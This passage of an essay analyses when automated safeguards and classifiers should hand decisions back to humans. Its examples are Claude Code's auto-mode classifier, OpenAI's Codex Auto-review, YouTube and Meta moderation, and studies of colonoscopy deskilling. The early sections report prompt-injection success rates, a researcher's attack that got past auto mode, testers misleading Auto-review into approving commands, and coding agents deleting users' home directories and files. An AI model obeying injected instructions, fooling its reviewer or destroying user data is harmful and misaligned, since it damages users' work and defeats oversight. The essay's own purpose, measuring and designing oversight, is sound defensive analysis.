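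The second test concerned prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping the agent will follow them. Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the attempts succeeded. This result provides very little evidence about the classifier, because the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks. Even without auto mode, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, or about 2 attempts in 2,160 if that average covers the same three models.

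No attack succeeded in the 72 test scenarios, but attacks could still succeed in others. If repeated runs of a scenario count as a single trial, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 4% for the share of similar scenarios in which an attack would succeed. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes a demonstration that the security researcher Rehberger published on August 26, less than two weeks after the change of default. An attack on one of the same models in auto mode worked in three of five runs, and two variants worked in three and four of five. Five runs are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that some attacks outside the test work.

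### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar system for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex works in a sandbox and asks permission only when it needs to act outside it. A separate agent now answers those requests instead of the user.

In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after three. With manual approval, Codex would have asked the user 720 times. Auto-review stops the agent after repeated refusals.

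The sandbox helps because its limits don't depend on anyone's judgment. A mistaken approval can still do harm, but an action that stays inside the sandbox can't reach blocked files or networks. But auto-review doesn't cover actions inside the sandbox, which can still damage the project the agent is working on.

In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent went too far, close to the classifier's 89% in Anthropic's study. The two figures come from different cases, so they can't be used to rank the systems. OpenAI also didn't publish a comparison of Auto-review with people on dangerous actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers had misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that it can't be relied on to stop a model that strategically hides its intentions.

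Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both companies' systems on the same 72 scenarios. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with Auto-review and 19.03% with no restrictions, so Auto-review and the sandbox together stopped roughly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so these figures may no longer apply.

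### Deleted files, and what would undo the default

Stories of agents deleting people's work continued after the change. Tom's Hardware reported one on August 28 in *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, and TechRadar reported another on September 25 in *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. In November, a law professor lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* in Tom's Hardware.

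A story about a coding agent deleting files is evidence against the classifier only if auto mode was on and the classifier approved the deletion. The worst accidents may happen when no check is running. After GPT-5.6 deleted some Codex users' files in July, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said this most commonly happened in full access mode, with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review in use (quoted in Willison, 2026).

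Even accidents caused by commands the classifier approved would not show that manual prompts were safer. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 clearly dangerous commands in a month. At the rates in Anthropic's study, about 110 would run in auto mode, and about 864 would run if people answered the prompts. Either number would lead to many news reports, so a regulator or customer would need to know how many dangerous commands the agents had attempted.

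Anthropic can temporarily turn auto mode off from its own servers, and administrators can turn it off for their organisations, but Anthropic's August announcement doesn't specify a miss rate or incident that would make manual approval the default again. Utah's agreement with Doctronic likewise allows a reversal without specifying a result that would require one.

A stated condition would be useful because the classifier keeps changing. In March it ran on Sonnet 4.6, but the default model is now Sonnet 5. Anthropic has also added rules about what to block.

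Checking approved actions at random would be a slow way to detect a decline, as with Utah's monthly samples of renewals. If 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous and the classifier misses 11% of those, reviewers would have to read about 90,000 approved actions to find one miss. Testing the classifier on planted dangerous commands would be far more efficient and would need no paid testers. Anthropic could run each new version on about 1,000 fresh commands of this kind and commit to withholding any version that blocked fewer than 85%. A version as good as the one in the August study would almost never fail by chance, while one that blocked only 80% would almost always fail.

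## What it takes to hand decisions back to people

Anthropic could make manual approval the default again by changing a setting, because its users are still at their keyboards. An organisation that has replaced paid reviewers with a classifier can go back only if it still has reviewers who are good at the work. It also needs a way to notice when the classifier is doing badly.

### YouTube's reviewers go home

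YouTube's classifiers normally flag videos that may break its rules, and people decide whether to remove them. Human reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). YouTube's list of notices (2021) records that on March 16, 2020, the company announced that it was reducing staff in its offices and that automated systems would start removing some videos without human review. The company made this change because it was short of people, not because the classifiers had passed a test.

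YouTube chose to let its classifiers remove more videos, knowing that some would be harmless. The alternative was to limit removals to what its remaining reviewers could check, which would have left more harmful videos online. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

The removal totals in this table come from Tubefilter (2020), the numbers of appeals from MyJoyOnline, and the success rates from YouTube. The other two rows are calculated from these figures.

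| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 163,000 |

Appeals doubled mainly because removals nearly doubled, so the number of appeals is weak evidence about accuracy. The share of appeals that succeeded is better evidence that the classifiers were making more mistakes than people had.

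Nobody outside YouTube can tell how many more removals were wrong. YouTube reinstated 1.4% of the removed videos, but owners did not appeal 97% of removals. They had less reason to appeal because YouTube mostly gave no strikes (formal penalties against a channel) for videos removed without human review. If the appealed videos were typical, half of the 11.4 million removals were wrong. That estimate is almost certainly too high, since people who know they broke the rules seldom appeal. Reviewing a random sample of 2,000 removed videos would have measured the share of wrong removals to within about two percentage points.

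In September, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back more human reviewers and that machines could not be as precise as people. The return was only partial, and in April 2021 YouTube said it would continue to rely more on technology because infections were rising in parts of the world.

YouTube could hand decisions back to its human reviewers because it still had them. Search Engine Journal puts the team at 10,000 people, who had been doing this work until March and needed little retraining. Appeals also exposed errors, because the owner of a removed video usually notices and has a reason to complain. YouTube had presented the change as an emergency measure from the beginning, so it could go back without admitting failure. But it had not announced an error rate at which it would stop relying on the classifier, so the episode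 is better evidence that a company can hand decisions back to people than that bad results will make it do so.

### Large platforms in 2025 and 2026

YouTube still combines automated systems with human reviewers, and in March 2025 it added a step in which a person may check whether a video is suitable for advertising. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is instead moving toward more automation. It said in March that it would deploy more advanced AI to enforce its rules once the systems "consistently perform better than our current methods", and would rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). People would keep a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

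By June, LLMs had taken over about half of the requests that Meta used to send to human reviewers, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. The summary also says human review could fall by more than 90% for some types of content. The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, applies the 90% figure to staff, which is a much larger claim.

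In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that "skeleton teams" were now doing the moderating. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that layoffs had cut some groups by half or two-thirds, whereas Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, says half or two-thirds of the staff remained. The employees said the AI handled nuance badly, especially outside English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

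Both accounts could be true, because an average can improve while results for a small group get worse. If mistakes doubled in languages that make up 5% of posts and fell by 19% in all the others, the overall number would still be 13% lower. Meta would have to publish results by language to answer its employees.

Meta's March statement gives a condition for deploying the AI but none for withdrawing it. One employee described trying to contact certain teams and finding that they no longer existed. If the AI later did badly in the languages those teams covered, Meta would have to hire and train people before it could hand decisions back to them.

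### Does skill fade?

Reviewers who keep their jobs may still get worse at them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this decline at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

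In late 2021, the clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. Because they were taking part in a trial, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average.

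If the software caused the fall, trials of such software may have exaggerated its benefit. The doctors' detection rate was 28.4% before they ever used the software. After its introduction, the rate was 25.3% with the software and 22.4% without it. A trial that compares only the last two rates is comparing the software with doctors whose unaided detection rate had already fallen.

The study was observational, however, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which might have shown whether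 it did. Detection also fell most at the two clinics that had started highest, and some of that drop may have been a return to normal after a few months of unusually high detection. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, though there were too few of them for this to be very reassuring.

In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors naturally practise a task less when a tool does it reliably, and that this is dangerous only if hospitals don't preserve the skills needed when the tool fails. They recommended measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling periods of work with the AI switched off. In their reply to this and other letters, the Polish researchers described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for proper trials.

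Working with the AI switched off may not be enough. The Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without the software after it arrived, so if it caused their decline, that unaided work did not prevent it. Measuring unaided performance therefore seems the more important half of the advice.

In a later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no loss of skill. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the period with AI, 26.7% during it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, which was no real change from the start once the researchers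 had adjusted for differences between patients.

The Norwegian trial is closer to a real reversal, because the doctors stopped using the AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after the AI is removed. But their confidence interval for the experienced doctors is also consistent with a fall from about 28% to about 23%, and the software did not help these doctors, so they may never have relied on it much. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that a Japanese team led by Okumura also saw no decline over three years at one hospital, although some of the software's developers were on that team.

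Loss of skill is therefore plausible but not established. In all these studies, the doctors kept doing colonoscopies. A reviewer who no longer sees any cases could well lose more skill, but none of the studies tested that.

### Finding misses that nobody sees

Once people stop checking the cases a classifier passes, the number of reported misses may fall to zero simply because no one is looking for them.

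Auditing a random sample of the passed cases corrects this. Suppose 1 passed case in 1,000 is normally a miss. An audit of 10,000 passed cases will then find 10 on average, but the number will vary by chance. If the misses are independent, the probability of finding exactly k of them when the average is m is

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

When m is 10, there is a 5% chance of finding 16 or more misses. If misses double, m becomes 20 and that chance rises to 84%. An organisation could therefore set a trigger at 16 misses. The table shows how audit size affects how well a trigger works.

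| Passed cases audited | Misses normally expected | Trigger | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 10 | 3% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 16 | 5% | 84% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 28 | 5% | 98% |

With a 5% false-alarm rate, an organisation that audits 10,000 cases every month would have at least one false alarm in about 45% of years. Handing back every decision each time would be wasteful. A better first response is to audit another 10,000 cases immediately and act only if that count also reaches 16. Two false alarms in a row would happen only about once in 400 tries, while a real doubling would trigger both alarms 71% of the time.

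The trigger shows that more dangerous cases are getting through, but not why. The classifier may have got worse, or it may be missing the same share of twice as many dangerous cases. If the number of cases it flags has also doubled, the second explanation is more likely.

Auditors also make mistakes, and as their skill fades, a classifier can look better than it is. If there are 10 misses and auditors recognise 80% of them, they will report 8. If the misses then double to 20 while the auditors' recognition rate falls to 40%, they will still report 8. To detect this, an organisation can slip known dangerous cases into the audit and count how many the auditors catch. The added cases also give auditors something to find, since people who see one dangerous case in 1,000 will soon expect none.

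Choosing cases by the classifier's score makes an audit more efficient. Suppose 80% of all misses are among the tenth of passed cases with the most suspicious scores. Auditing 10,000 cases from that tenth would turn up about 80 misses, instead of about 10 in a random sample of all passed cases. But some of the audit must still come from the other nine-tenths, because they contain the misses the classifier was most confident about.

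### Adding up the evidence week by week

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total of how far results have been worse than expected. Unlike a monthly count, it includes earlier months, and people can act on it before the month is over. Okumura's team used one to follow doctors' detection rates, and it works equally well for a classifier.

Suppose auditors check 2,500 passed cases a week. They should find 2.5 misses on average, or 5 if the rate has doubled. The chart needs a reference value between the two, such as 3.5, and each week's total is

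S(new) = max(0, S(old) + misses found − 3.5)

A good week lowers S, but never below zero, so a long good record can't offset a later decline. The alarm goes off when S reaches 5. If the auditors find 2, 3, 5, 4, 6 and 4 misses in six successive weeks, S is 0, 0, 1.5, 2, 4.5 and 5, and the alarm goes off in the sixth week. A monthly trigger at 16 would not have gone off after the first four weeks, which contain only 14 misses, and the next monthly count would not be due until week eight.

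With these settings, the chart gives a false alarm about once every 120 weeks on average, compared with once every 82 weeks for the monthly trigger. It takes about four weeks to detect a doubling of misses, only slightly faster than the monthly trigger. Its advantage would be much larger if misses increased fivefold, because it would raise an alarm in the first week almost nine times out of ten.

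### A higher bar for the classifier's return

After people have taken the decision back, someone has to decide when the classifier may have it again. Using the same threshold for both decisions would work badly. Suppose the classifier now misses an average of 15 cases per monthly audit of 10,000, and people take charge after any audit with 16 or more misses, while the classifier takes charge after any other. The audit would find 16 or more misses in about 43% of months, so the decision would change hands roughly every other month. Each change costs money and leaves staff unsure who is responsible.

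If the classifier instead needs 10 or fewer misses in a month to return, it has a 12% chance of returning in any month and would stay out for about eight months on average. A classifier that was back to its normal rate would return in less than two. The classifier can qualify to return while running in shadow mode, and because people are then judging every case, they can check far more than a sample. A low count of misses should not be enough by itself, because the decline may happen again if engineers never found its cause.

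A high bar for returning decisions to the classifier is harmful when people are the worse judges. In Anthropic's study, people stopped so few dangerous commands that even a classifier that had lost half its ability would have been safer. In that case, it would be better to go back to the previous version of the classifier or narrow the current one's scope than to hand decisions to people. California can now narrow the scope of driverless cars in a similar way, through partial restrictions. Claude Code's pause after three blocks in a row usually lasts only a few commands, so it doesn't need a high bar.

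### Emergency stops and expiry dates

Counting misses is too slow when a single event reveals a serious fault or when hundreds of cases go wrong in an hour. In those situations, an organisation needs an emergency stop that a named person can use at once, without first proving what went wrong.

Someone must also decide beforehand what happens to cases that arrive after the classifier stops. If it was handling 100,000 cases a day and the available staff can review 5,000, the other 95,000 must go through unchecked, wait, or be refused. Refusing is sensible for a command that deletes files, and waiting is usually fine for a routine cervical smear, but neither is acceptable for a sepsis alarm. YouTube had too few reviewers in 2020 and sent those who returned to what it called the highest impact areas first. A rehearsal on a small share of cases would reveal practical problems, such as reviewers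 whose passwords no longer work.

An expiry date deals with the opposite problem, in which nothing dramatic happens and nobody gets round to checking. Critics no longer have to show that the classifier has become worse, because its supporters have to show that it is still good enough. If they don't, the decision goes back to people. Doctronic's agreement with Utah had a term of 12 months. A year of monthly audits like those above would cover 120,000 passed cases and find about 120 misses, enough to estimate the miss rate to within about 18%. Permission should also end when the developer replaces the model.

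Officials can renew a permission without reading the evidence. A renewal date is also little use if the reviewers have left by then, because refusing to renew would leave nobody to do the work. The date should fall before their contracts end.

### What it costs to keep people in practice

Suppose 50 reviewers used to judge 100,000 cases a week, 2,000 each, and a classifier now does this work. At the same pace, one person would need about five weeks to audit 10,000 cases. Auditing that many every month would therefore take one or two full-time reviewers, far too few to take over from the classifier in an emergency.

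If the organisation is willing to pay for a tenth of the old reviewing hours, it could keep five of the 50 reviewers full time, or it could move all 50 to other jobs and have each of them review cases for half a day a week. Both plans use the same number of reviewing hours, but the second leaves the organisation with 50 people who know the rules and have judged recent cases. Their half-day should include cases the classifier flagged as well as ones it passed, so that they see enough dangerous cases to stay familiar with them.

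Nobody knows whether half a day a week is enough. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling. An organisation would have to test its reviewers regularly on cases with known answers and give them more practice if their scores fell.

Keeping a reserve of human reviewers costs much less than the organisation saves by using the classifier. Keeping a tenth of the reviewing hours gives up about a tenth of the savings on reviewers' wages, and the Financial Times's sources expected Meta's change to save billions of dollars a year. The reserve is still easy to cut, because it seems to achieve nothing in a year when the classifier works well.
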